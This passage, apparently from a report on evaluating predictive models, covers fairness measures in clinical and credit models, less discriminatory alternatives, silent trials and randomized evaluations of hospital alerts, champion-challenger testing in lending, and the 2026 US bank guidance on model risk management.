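Every group gained, and the gap between white and Asian patients shrank by 48 (confidence interval 32 to 66). Enrolling a random 5% of people would also have narrowed the gap, by 25, but only because unnecessary treatment left both groups worse off. Measuring only the gap would have made this look like an improvement.

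Groups compete for treatment only when it is scarce. In a second example, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues assumed that a lung cancer program could scan just 3% of people. Favoring the most deprived fifth of the population could raise that group's score by up to 4.2 per 10,000 while lowering the overall score by at most 0.8. A health service could reasonably accept that trade-off.

Some researchers cited by Matos and colleagues argue that performance naturally varies between groups, so a hospital should require a model to meet a minimum standard for each group, not perform equally well for all of them. This seems the better rule for medicine, provided that the recorded outcome is a fair measure. If it isn't, a model can be perfectly calibrated in every group and still predict the wrong thing, as when Obermeyer and colleagues found cost being used as a measure of health.

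The case for equal error rates is stronger in lending, where a flag usually means a refusal. But equalizing them typically requires different risk thresholds for different groups, so a lender might approve a group A applicant with a 15% risk of default and refuse a group B applicant with a 12% risk. Some of the people approved under the looser threshold would default and be worse off for it. Calibration isn't enough either. A lender could assign everyone in a poor neighborhood the neighborhood's average risk, which would be perfectly calibrated, and refuse them all. With better information about individual applicants, the lender would refuse fewer people who would repay and approve fewer who would default, without needing different thresholds.

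### Noisier credit scores and who gains from machine learning

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) measured how much less lenders know about some applicants than others. They linked the credit records of 50 million US consumers from 2009 to 2017 to data on income, addresses and mortgages, and inferred race and ethnicity from names and neighborhoods. To measure repayment by applicants who were refused a mortgage, they used missed payments on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, over the following 24 months.

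VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, had an AUC that was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for applicants in the bottom quarter of incomes than for the rest. A 7% drop would reduce an AUC of 0.85 to 0.79.

Blattner and Nelson built their own models to find the cause of the gap. Neither fitting a separate model to each group nor giving minority and low-income applicants more weight narrowed it much, even with machine learning and hundreds of inputs. About half of the gap came from differences in the credit files themselves, such as fewer loans, shorter histories and past defaults. These differences can persist because an applicant who is refused a loan also loses the chance to build a longer record.

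They then simulated mortgage lending with equally precise scores for all groups, and the disparities in approval rates fell by about half. The simulation relied partly on evidence that banks approved more applicants just before regulators checked how well the banks served local communities. The estimate assumes the rest of the market stays the same, so it shows how much the missing information matters but not how to obtain it. The cash-flow data that FinRegLab tested are one possible source of that information.

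*Credit Scores* (2024) reports more encouraging results for better models. It compares a machine-learning model with a widely used credit score and, according to its abstract, finds the model more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it handles poor data better. The two studies partly address different questions, since accuracy can improve for a group without closing the gap with others. But their findings still conflict on how much a better model can learn from a limited credit history.

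A more accurate model can leave some borrowers worse off. Suppose a simple model gives 100 people a 10% risk of default, and the lender approves anyone below 12%. A more flexible model correctly separates them into 60 people at 5% and 40 at 17.5%. The average risk is still 10%, but the lender now refuses those 40 people. If the simple model had put a group at 14%, the lender would already have refused everyone in it, so the same kind of improvement could only add approvals.

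In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) forecast default on US mortgages with both traditional and machine-learning models. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning. A flexible model could produce this result by finding more complicated patterns in the permitted inputs or by using those inputs to infer a borrower's race. The researchers attributed the result mainly to the more complicated patterns, so checking for hidden stand-ins for race would not have prevented most of the effect.

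*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. With logistic regression, the AUC was 0.734 and a marginalized group's approval rate was 67% of the comparison group's. A neural network raised the AUC to 0.792 but lowered the relative approval rate to 58%. The study covers only one lender, and a gap in approvals doesn't by itself show that the forecasts were wrong for either group.

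### Race and sex as inputs

Removing race from a model can help or harm the group concerned. The best-known medical case involves an equation that estimates current kidney function. US transplant centers use it much as they would a forecast, because patients can start to build up waiting time once their estimated function falls low enough. According to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*, the older equations included race and could overestimate kidney function in Black patients, which delayed their access to the waiting list.

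In June 2022, the US transplant network required centers to use kidney-function equations that don't include race for new registrations. Centers also had to correct the waiting times of eligible Black candidates who were already listed. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed up 274 such candidates at one center. It found that 109 (40%) were credited with extra waiting time, averaging 2.7 years with a median of 1.7. Another 104 (38%) got none because the necessary laboratory records were unavailable.

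The kidney equation made Black patients look healthier than they may have been. The diabetes model made a similar error when ethnicity was left out, and underestimated the risk for Asian and Black patients. The Asian group's score was 32 per 10,000 lower (confidence interval 16 to 49) than with ethnicity included, because more people who would develop diabetes missed the program.

*A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* describes growing scrutiny of the use of race as a model input, because of evidence that it may worsen inequities. One concern is that race often stands in for factors that could be measured directly, such as income or access to care. A hospital can build the model with and without race, then compare calibration and net benefit in each group. If including race improves decisions for the patients concerned, anyone who removes it should justify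 making those decisions worse.

Lenders have less choice, because US fair-lending law bars them from using race or sex to set terms. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) examined the consequences in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, using 79,251 personal loans made by a US online platform in 2019. They compared profits, reasoning that a lender that prices risk accurately should earn similar returns from each group. Default rates are harder to interpret, because if a lender correctly approves everyone below a 10% risk, a group with more people at 9% will default more often even though the same rule applied to all.

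Annual returns were 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers and 8.3% to 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. They were 8.3% on loans to men and 9.1% on loans to women. The lender withheld its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues rebuilt a model from the same inputs. The model underestimated default risk for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women, which could explain the differences in returns. The lender's interest rates supported this explanation, because at any given rate Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

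Adding race and gender to the rebuilt model corrected the calibration but raised the AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667. A tester who looked only at the AUC would have concluded that the two inputs didn't matter. In the researchers' simulation, approvals fell by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and rose by 1.5 points for women, while the average interest rate for Black borrowers rose by 0.8 points.

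So a rule meant to protect both groups appears to favor Black borrowers on price and to disadvantage women. Changing it to give equal prices for equal risk would mean charging some people more because of their race, and more data can't settle whether that is acceptable. The audit is also limited because it inferred race and gender from names and locations and could assess prices only for people who received loans.

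### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Models with the same accuracy can make different decisions about the same people, as the earlier stability tests showed, and they can also approve different shares of each group. A lender may therefore be able to find a less discriminatory alternative, a model that serves its purpose equally well with a smaller gap in approval rates between groups. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that such alternatives exist in nearly all cases where a model has unequal effects, and that companies should have a duty to make reasonable efforts to find them.

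A search for a less discriminatory model can be simple. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) refitted a random forest up to 100 times on random resamples of a standard data set, then chose the version with the smallest gap in selection rates between groups on separate evaluation data. On a third set of records, the chosen versions had a smaller gap on average and were no less useful. But the more versions the researchers tried, the less likely they were to have picked the one with the smallest gap on the third set, because luck played a larger part in the choice.

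Narrowing the gap in approval rates between groups does not always make a model less accurate. Laufer and colleagues proved that equal approval rates and accuracy must conflict only above a certain level of accuracy, which they measure as the share of good applicants approved minus the share of bad applicants approved, with an optional weight on the second share. For example, if 90% of one group and 80% of another would repay, a perfect model would approve the groups at different rates. With equal group sizes and equal weights, the conflict is unavoidable only above a score of 0.94. A model that approves 80% of good applicants and 40% of bad ones scores 0.40. The proof shows that a better set of decisions exists, but it does not show that a lender could find it using the information in applicants' files.

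Alcarva's results suggest that making approval rates more equal sometimes reduces accuracy, but the loss can be small. Reweighting the development data raised the marginalized group's relative approval rate to 85% and lowered AUC by 0.011. Another method, which penalizes a model if its output reveals a person's group, achieved 84% with an AUC of 0.765, compared with 0.792 for the original neural network. Neither method would count as an alternative if alternatives had to be as accurate as the original model. A lender or court has to decide how much loss of accuracy is acceptable.

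Companies may also object that the search for a less discriminatory model never ends. Laufer and colleagues proved that finding the least discriminatory model can be computationally intractable, but that a company with full information about the population can feasibly find a close approximation. This weakens the objection considerably, because a reasonable search doesn't have to find the best possible model.

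The most serious objection is that someone challenging a lender can almost always build a model that looks accurate and fair on past records, simply by overfitting them. Laufer and colleagues therefore argue that courts should judge a model by how well it can reasonably be expected to perform in future, and be more skeptical of a complicated alternative to a simple model. They also note that a challenger may have data collected after the lender's model launched, which the lender could not have used. Such data can help improve the next model, but they are weak evidence that the lender chose badly at the time.

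*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* offers a statistical test of whether the data contradict the assumption that no better alternative to a lender's model exists. The alternative has to be at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, so a model can't qualify by being less accurate for one group. If one group is small, the test may miss a real alternative, so a negative result doesn't prove that the lender has the best model available.

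A lender should confirm its chosen alternative on records it did not use in the search. It should also recheck calibration in each group, because a model can equalize approvals by overstating one group's risk or understating the other's.

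## Silent trials and tests of the effect on people

A model that passes every test on stored records can still fail on a hospital's live systems, or work as designed without helping anyone. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* (2026), a review of AI in women's reproductive health, describes the usual steps for checking for both problems. The hospital first runs the model on live data without showing staff the forecasts. It then lets a few staff use them in a pilot, and finally compares patients' outcomes with and without the model.

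### Running the model out of sight

In a silent trial, the model makes forecasts about real patients as they arrive, but the staff treating them never see the forecasts and make their usual decisions. The testers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. Because nobody acts on the forecasts, they can't be self-fulfilling. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for such trials in pathology, specifies a frozen model, one that nobody changes during the trial.

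Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe in *The silent trial* a failure that no test on stored records had revealed. Their model forecast, from an ultrasound image, whether an infant with a swollen kidney would eventually need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original images. In a silent trial on 523 kidneys in late 2020, the AUC was 0.50, and the model flagged every kidney at the chosen threshold.

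The researchers first suspected that the cause was the patients' characteristics, because these patients were younger than those in the development data and more often had the problem in the right kidney. Giving the model each patient's age and the side affected raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new ones as JPEGs raised the AUC to about 0.85. The researchers had now used the trial's data to repair the model, so those data were no longer an independent test. They ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, and the AUC was 0.91.

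Most declines are smaller. In *From prediction to practice* (2026), McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues forecast which patients would miss MRI appointments at the University Hospital of Zurich. The model's AUC fell from 0.65 on held-out records to 0.61 over 13 months of silent use. One of its most informative inputs was whether the reason for the appointment had been left blank. It was blank for 13% to 15% of appointments from 2015 to 2019, but later for only 5% or 6%. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (2026) also reports lower scores in a three-month silent phase than on past records, although its system detects side effects in doctors' notes rather than forecasting them.

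Besides accuracy, testers in a silent trial can measure how many alerts each nurse would have received per shift, how many forecasts failed because an input was missing, and how long each forecast took to appear. They can also compare the time of each hidden alert with the time staff first acted. At the hospital that displayed deterioration scores as colored icons, a silent trial could have shown that clinicians usually acted well before the alert. Running the trial for several months helps because performance can vary from month to month. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026) describes a silent trial that stored length-of-stay forecasts for 1,052 pediatric admissions and checked the results monthly for six months.

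A silent trial can't show how people will respond to the forecasts. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) makes this point about workload, since hidden forecasts can't save a pathologist any time. They can't distract or mislead anyone either, so a model that would do harm by causing too many alerts may look safe. The testers also need a rule for what to do if they notice that staff have missed a patient in danger. If they warn the staff, they have to record the warning, because that patient's outcome no longer reflects usual care.

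Silent trials are spreading faster than agreement on how to run them. A 2026 review by Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries, according to *STEP*. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that these trials varied hugely and that no formal guidelines exist. Some used measures with little clinical value, while others did not describe how the model performed in a clinical setting. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, another scoping review from 2026, also found that methods varied and that there was no standard.

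McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, argue that the main thing missing is local evidence of performance, fairness and safety. Their project, CANAIRI, is writing guidance for silent trials, and McCradden would like such trials to become mandatory. The case for this is good, because a silent trial is a small burden compared with the failures it can catch. But without a minimum standard, a hospital could meet the requirement by reporting an AUC without counting the alerts.

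### Pilots

In a pilot, a few staff see the forecasts while someone watches what they do. The review of reproductive health recommends checking whether the alert reaches the right person, whether staff understand it, why they override it and what happens when the system fails. It also recommends suspending the model if a required input is unavailable or performance falls outside limits set in advance.

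Watching staff at work can reveal problems that software tests miss. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a tool used at Penda, a group of clinics in Kenya. The tool uses a language model to review clinicians' decisions during a visit and warn them of possible errors. Observers found that many clinics' computers were too slow to deliver the feedback in near-real time, a problem that testing before launch had not shown.

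A pilot is too small to show whether a forecast reduces deaths. If a ward has 500 stays during the pilot and 1% normally end in death, the hospital should expect five deaths, and a drop to two or three could easily be luck. Testers should therefore judge a pilot by what staff did, such as how many flagged patients they assessed within an hour, and measure the effect on deaths in a larger study.

### Comparing patients with and without the model

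The larger study needs a comparison group, and the choice of group largely determines how far anyone should trust the result.

| Design | Who gets the model | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after | Everyone, from one date | Other changes around the same time |
| Stepped-wedge | Every ward eventually, in random order | Changes over time that the analysis fails to remove |
| Cluster-randomized | Randomly chosen wards or hospitals | Chance differences between a small number of wards |
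| Patient-randomized | Randomly chosen patients | Staff applying what they learn from alerts to everyone |

Before-and-after studies are the easiest to run. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) compared two ward areas of a UK hospital before and after it began automatically sending abnormal vital signs to a rapid response team. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%), while the number of patients with orders not to attempt resuscitation rose from 99 to 135. The study can't separate the effect of the alerts from the effect of other differences in patients or care.

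The best-known result for COMPOSER, a deep-learning model for sepsis, has the same weakness. Boussina and colleagues (2024) reported that the death rate among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points after two emergency departments in San Diego introduced the model. They compared about five months of use with the nearly two years before it, which included large waves of covid-19. They adjusted for trends and patient characteristics, but because both departments introduced the model at the same time, they can't separate its effect from the effects of other changes that winter.

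A study can also go wrong by comparing patients whose alerts staff answered with those whose alerts went unanswered. The main study of TREWS, a sepsis warning system, made this comparison. Scientific American reports that doctors and nurses used TREWS in more than 760,000 patient encounters at five Johns Hopkins sites. Adams and colleagues (2022) found that, after adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among sepsis patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, the Korean study from the first section, grouped patients similarly.

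The Zurich study shows how misleading it can be to compare patients who answered a call with those who did not. After the silent trial, McMahon and colleagues had a staff member phone patients at high risk of missing their scan. Of all the patients the hospital tried to reach, 21.9% missed their appointments, almost the same as the 22.0% in a control group of 460 high-risk patients whom nobody called. Yet the rate was 18.4% among the 158 who answered and 26.7% among the 116 who did not, which on its own would suggest that a call cuts missed appointments by almost a third. The most likely explanation is that people who answer the phone are also more likely to attend.

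The Zurich trial could have missed a small benefit from the calls. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 percentage points better to 6 points worse, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall of around 10 points. The hospital also put every high-risk patient into the control group on days when it made no calls, so not every assignment was random. Even so, the trial's comparison of everyone called with everyone not called is much better evidence than the comparison of people who answered with people who didn't.

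A stepped-wedge trial lets a hospital give every ward the model while still making a randomized comparison. All wards start without the model and switch to it in random order, perhaps five wards every two months. The analysis compares wards that have switched with wards that have not in the same month. Using the same month matters because the periods without the model mostly come first. If mortality is falling everywhere, simply comparing average mortality with and without the model would make the model appear to have caused the fall.

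The SCREEN trial (Arabi and colleagues, 2025) used this design for sepsis alerts on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia, with 60,055 patients. After adjustment, the alerts reduced deaths in hospital within 90 days by about 15%. Part of the trial took place during the covid-19 pandemic, which would have ruined a before-and-after comparison. The alerts came from a simple rule, not machine learning. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) describes the plan for a stepped-wedge trial of a machine-learning system in several Korean hospitals. Some of the researchers work for VUNO, which makes software that forecasts cardiac arrests. The trial should provide much stronger evidence than the earlier Korean studies, which were not randomized.

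In a cluster-randomized trial, chance decides which wards get the model, and both groups run over the same months. The cost is precision, because patients on the same ward share staff and habits. If m is the average number of patients per ward and ρ measures how alike outcomes are within a ward, then:

Effective sample size = number of patients / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

The trial of CONCERN, the score based on nurses' record-keeping, had 60,893 hospital stays on 74 units, or about 823 per unit. These stays provided as much information as about 33,000 independent stays if ρ, the correlation between outcomes on the same unit, was 0.001, but only as much as about 6,600 if it was 0.01.

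Randomizing individual patients avoids this loss, but the same nurse may see alerts for one patient and not the next. A nurse who learns from the alerts to look out for fast breathing will probably do so for every patient, which makes the model look less useful than it is. Staff can also undo the randomization. In a trial on a US cardiology ward, some beds had a display of predicted risk and others did not. Clinicians moved patients who seemed sicker to beds with the display, which could make a useful display look harmful. In *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) judged the trial to be at high risk of bias because of these moves.

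Whichever design they choose, testers should run the model silently in the comparison group, as Penda did, so that they can compare flagged patients who got an alert with flagged patients who would have got one. Suppose a model flags 10% of patients, and alerts cut deaths among them from 10% to 8%, while 1% of all other patients die either way. A trial that compares only flagged patients needs less than half as many people as one that compares everybody. But it would miss any harm to unflagged patients whom staff neglected while answering alerts, so testers should check those patients' outcomes too.

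### Benefit, no effect and harm

CONCERN has the best result so far of any machine-learning deterioration score. *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported a 35.6% lower risk of death and an 11.2% shorter stay when the trial came out in April 2025. The mortality result rests on a fair number of deaths. If stays were divided about equally, then at the mortality rates given earlier, roughly 170 patients would have died in the units with the score and 290 in those without it.

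The result for length of stay was wrong. The researchers have since published a correction, and Yin and colleagues give the corrected figure as a reduction of about 4%. Another widely quoted figure appears in CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients*, where David Albers, one of the researchers, says that 12% more people left the hospital alive. This is impossible because about 99% of patients in the comparison units already left alive. The 12% more likely describes how quickly patients went home, in which case the correction may have reduced it too.

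Wilson and colleagues (2021) found no overall benefit, and possible harm, from alerts about acute kidney injury. They randomly assigned 6,030 patients at six US hospitals to two groups and showed alerts only to the doctors of one group. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury, compared with 20.9% in the other group. At the two non-teaching hospitals, however, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% in the other group.

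That difference came from only 765 patients, and the researchers could not explain it by changes in treatment, so it may be partly chance. It is still a strong reason not to assume that an alert is harmless. The alert reported an injury that blood tests had already revealed rather than forecasting one, but a forecast reaches doctors in the same way and can prompt the same unnecessary or harmful treatment.

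Yin and colleagues combined the randomized evidence on ward monitoring up to 2026. They found 28 trials, but only six were similar enough for the main analysis of deaths. The odds of death were 1.22 times as high with predictive models as with standard care, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.61 to 2.31. If 2% of patients die under standard care, that interval corresponds to a death rate of 1.2% to 4.5% with a predictive model. The result for transfers to intensive care was just as inconclusive, and the researchers had very low confidence in all these comparisons.

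This is weak evidence against predictive alerts. Only the 2014 US trial of 571 patients and the cardiology trial in which staff moved patients between beds tested predictive models; the other four trials did not. The main analysis does not include CONCERN, which covered intensive care as well as ordinary units, or the trial of electrocardiogram-based warnings, which found lower mortality. A hospital can reasonably conclude that some predictive systems save lives, but it can't assume that another system will do so just because its AUC is similar.

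### Why an accurate model may change nothing

Between a correct forecast and a saved life, several things have to go right. Take the earlier hospital, where 500 of 10,000 patients deteriorate and the model flags 400 of them. Suppose staff don't already know about 40% of those patients, respond to half of the alerts, and have a treatment that prevents one death for every five patients they reach in this way:

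Deaths prevented = 400 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 16

If a better model flagged 450 of the 500, it would prevent 18 deaths. If the hospital kept the old model but persuaded staff to respond to 80% of alerts, it would prevent about 26. These shares are invented, and in practice they depend on each other, because the patients who are easiest for a model to flag are often those staff have already noticed. But the calculation shows why a higher AUC may hardly affect patients.

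Trials have found failures at each of these points. On the ward with the colored icons, staff usually knew already and left most alerts unacknowledged. Kidney injury is an example of a condition that lacks an effective treatment. After their alerts failed, some of the same researchers sent doctors specific advice from a kidney specialist and a pharmacist in a trial of 4,003 patients (Aklilu and colleagues, 2024). Doctors followed more of the recommendations, but 19.8% of patients had one of the same bad outcomes, compared with 18.4% under usual care. The difference could easily be due to chance, and it gives no sign that better or earlier alerts would have helped.

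Yin and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not choose a system by algorithm type alone. Two hospitals could use the same model and get different results if one sends alerts to a nurse with clear instructions and the other displays a number on a screen that nobody is responsible for checking. A trial therefore tests the model together with the hospital's response to its output, and the trial report has to describe both.

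### Overrides and over-reliance

Hospitals and lenders usually let staff overrule a model, which helps only if staff tend to do so when the model is wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a software fault had made some risk scores wrong. Call workers did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They had other information about the family, which let them notice when a score did not fit.

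People make worse decisions with a faulty model when they have little reason to doubt it. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure and asked for the cause. Clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, and showing them how the model had reached its answer did not significantly help. This was an online survey, so the effect could be quite different in size on a real ward. But the study undermines the common assurance that a faulty model is safe because a doctor makes the final decision.

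Loan officers can also override a model without appearing to. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) studied a large European bank whose officers earned more for making more loans. When an application failed, some officers entered it again with different figures until it passed, and loans that took more attempts defaulted more often. A tester who counted only formal overrides would have concluded that staff followed the model. Discretion seemed to improve lenders' decisions in the slider experiment described earlier, so how officers are paid may matter as much as whether they can overrule the score.

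To judge whether staff are right to override a model, the tester needs outcomes for people on both sides of the decision. A lender therefore has to approve a random sample of the applicants whom its officers refused against the model's advice. Hospitals can test whether staff rely too much on forecasts by including some wrong ones in simulated cases during staff training, which puts no patient at risk.

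### Champion and challenger

Lenders use champion-challenger tests to compare the model in use (the champion) with a proposed replacement (the challenger). In the simplest version, the lender sends a random share of applicants to the challenger and compares profits and defaults. The car-loan experiment in the first section, which compared an algorithm with human underwriters, worked similarly.

This version is wasteful, because two good models make the same decision about most people. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan.

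| | Applicants | Default rate if approved |
|---|---|---|
| Both models approve | 5,500 | 4.2% |
| Only the champion approves | 500 | 14% |
| Only the challenger approves | 500 | 8% |
| Both models refuse | 3,500 | Unknown |

Each model approves 6,000 people, with a default rate of 5.0% for the champion and 4.5% for the challenger. The lender would need about 28,500 approved borrowers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If it compares only the applicants on whom the models disagree, the default rates are 14% and 8%, and it needs about 420 people in each group.

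Running the challenger silently gives the lender half of this comparison without any extra lending. It already lends to the people only the champion approves, so it will find out that 14% of them default. With the earlier profit figures, it loses an average of 40 on each of those loans. To find out how many of the people only the challenger approves would default, the lender has to lend to all of them or to a random sample. If 8% default, it will earn an average of 20 on each loan.

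Lenders can reduce their losses from a bad challenger by starting with small loans or credit limits. If 200 new borrowers have a 12% risk of default and the lender loses 90% of the limit on each default, its expected loss is 108,000 with limits of 5,000 but only 10,800 with limits of 500. It can then raise the limits of those who pay on time. However, someone who can repay 500 may not be able to repay 5,000, so good results with small loans don't prove that the model is right about larger ones. Raising limits for a random part of the group first would test this.

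The main constraint is time. A borrower whose first payment is due after one month can't be 90 days overdue until about the fourth month, and most defaults come later. A lender that enrolls applicants from January to June 2027 and counts defaults within 12 months won't have complete results until the end of June 2028. Payments 30 days late after three months are an earlier sign, useful for stopping a challenger that is clearly failing. They are less reliable for choosing the better model, because a model that is good at identifying people already short of money may be poor at identifying those who will lose their jobs next year.

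### Are trials too slow for models that change?

Developers update models far more often than anyone can run a large trial. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) described the plan for the CONCERN trial more than three years before the results came out. The cardiology trial took even longer. *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2021) described its plan, and the results came out in 2026. Epic, by contrast, released a new sepsis model a year after the University of Michigan published its test of the old one.

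*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes an argument by Rosenthal and colleagues that the traditional trial of a fixed model is increasingly unrealistic. This is clearest for systems built on language models, because the supplier may release a new version while the hospital changes its prompts and documents. *AI as an intervention* (2025) points out that randomized trials are also expensive, and recommends using silent trials and off-policy evaluation to choose which models to test in one. Off-policy evaluation uses past records to estimate what would have happened if staff had followed the model. It depends on the same assumptions about unrecorded reasons as the corrections for refused borrowers, so it is better for eliminating bad candidates than for proving that a good one works.

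Rosenthal and colleagues propose letting developers update a model during a trial, under rules set in advance and with continuous monitoring. The result then applies to the whole process of running and updating the system, which is what a hospital buys. But good results from earlier and later versions could hide a harmful update, so the trial needs to record which version produced each patient's forecast.

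A new version often won't need a new trial, which also weakens the objection about speed. If much of the benefit comes from the response to alerts, a trial of the old version remains informative as long as the new one flags mostly the same patients at about the same time. A hospital can check this by running both versions silently for a few weeks. If the old version flagged 1,000 patients and the new one flags 950 of them plus 50 others, the effect on patients is unlikely to change much. If the new one flags only 600 of them, or flags them six hours later, the old trial provides little evidence about the new version.

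Some trials are quick. The Zurich reminder trial took nine months, because the outcome was known within days of each call and staff needed no new equipment. Deaths are rarer and take longer to count, but a hospital with electronic records can assign wards by computer and collect the results automatically. The remaining delay still matters, because patients go without a useful system in the meantime. But skipping a trial can hide harm. Without a comparison group for the kidney alerts, nobody would have noticed that more patients were dying at two of the hospitals.

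A hospital can also keep testing a model after adopting it by leaving a small random share of wards without it. This becomes hard to defend once a trial has found that the model saves lives. But the hospital can still randomly assign wards to the current or updated version, as lenders do with champion and challenger models. Every ward then has a working model, and the hospital can compare each update fairly with the version before it.

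## What regulators require and what banks and hospitals do

Hospitals and lenders could run every test described so far, but US regulators require few of them. Bank supervisors publish testing guidance, which banks can depart from without criticism. Health regulators require evidence for some forecasts and leave hospitals to judge the rest. The European Union has passed a law that requires testing for credit scoring starting in December 2027.

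### US guidance for banks

For fifteen years, large US banks tested their models under guidance known as SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC's bulletin from the same day, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

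SR 26-2 covers complex models that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. This includes models that predict loan defaults using logistic regression or gradient-boosted trees. SR 26-2 does not cover fixed rules that lack such theory, such as refusing everyone who went bankrupt in the past two years, even though such a rule could turn away just as many people.

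Validation under the guidance starts with conceptual soundness, or whether the model's design suits its purpose. For a model that predicts loan defaults, the validator might ask why the developer defined default as 90 days overdue and whether the borrowers in the development data resemble today's applicants. A validator can't read through thousands of decision trees, so for some models the agencies accept other checks, such as measuring how much each input affects the forecasts or comparing the model with others.

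Validators also carry out outcomes analysis, which compares forecasts with what happened. Suppose a bank forecasts that 4% of 5,000 borrowers, or 200 people, will default, and 260 do. The excess of 60 is more than four times the typical chance variation of about 14, so the forecasts were almost certainly too low. Under the guidance, a bank considers adjusting or rebuilding a model when its errors exceed limits the bank set for itself. Defaults here were 30% above the forecast, which would lead to a review at a bank with a 20% limit but not at one with a 40% limit.

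In ongoing monitoring, a bank repeats these checks as products, customers and market conditions change. The agencies don't set how often. They mention out-of-sample and out-of-time tests only as examples of what testing may include.

According to the guidance, validation "generally occurs prior to a model's first use". A bank with an urgent business need can start sooner, but the agencies advise it to explain the model's limitations to those affected and to add controls, such as a cap on the model's use. A cap protects the bank fairly well. If the earlier lender, which earns 100 on a repaid loan and loses 900 on a default, makes only 1,000 loans with an untested model and 20% of the borrowers default, it loses 100,000 and can then stop. The cap doesn't help applicants who would have repaid but whom the untested model refuses.

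Many banks buy their models, and the seller may keep the code, data or method secret. The agencies still advise the bank to learn how the model works, what data the seller built it on and how well it performs. The bank can do outcomes analysis with only the scores and its own borrowers' repayments, but conceptual soundness is much harder to judge from outside. A bank could find that a bought score had stopped working but be unable to tell whether the problem was in the inputs, the outcome or the seller's latest update.

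### How much force the guidance has

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks may also need it if they rely heavily on models or use unusually complex ones. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require them to validate their models every year. Lenders that aren't banks fall outside the guidance.

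Even within a large bank, the amount of testing depends on what the agencies call materiality, which combines a model's purpose with how much of the bank's business it affects. A bank may do little more than list a model it considers immaterial and monitor its performance. This is reasonable for a forecast of how many customers will visit a branch, since a full validation could cost more than the forecast's errors.

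The guidance excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies describe both as new and rapidly changing. The guidance still covers a machine-learning model that forecasts default from past payments. But if a lender used a language model to summarize an applicant's bank statements for the default model, the guidance would cover only the default model. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies leave controls for the excluded systems to each bank's risk management. In April 2026 they planned to ask the public for information on how banks use AI, according to the OCC.

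The agencies state that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for failing to comply with SR 26-2, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or engage in unsafe or unsound practices. An examiner therefore can't object solely because a bank skipped an out-of-time test. The examiner has to connect the omission to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice, which will probably be easier after the bank has lost money.

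Supporters of the change can fairly argue that banks know their own models best and that fixed requirements encourage box-ticking. Banks also have a strong reason to catch errors that cost them money, but this incentive is much weaker for errors that mainly harm applicants.

### Errors that hardly cost the bank anything

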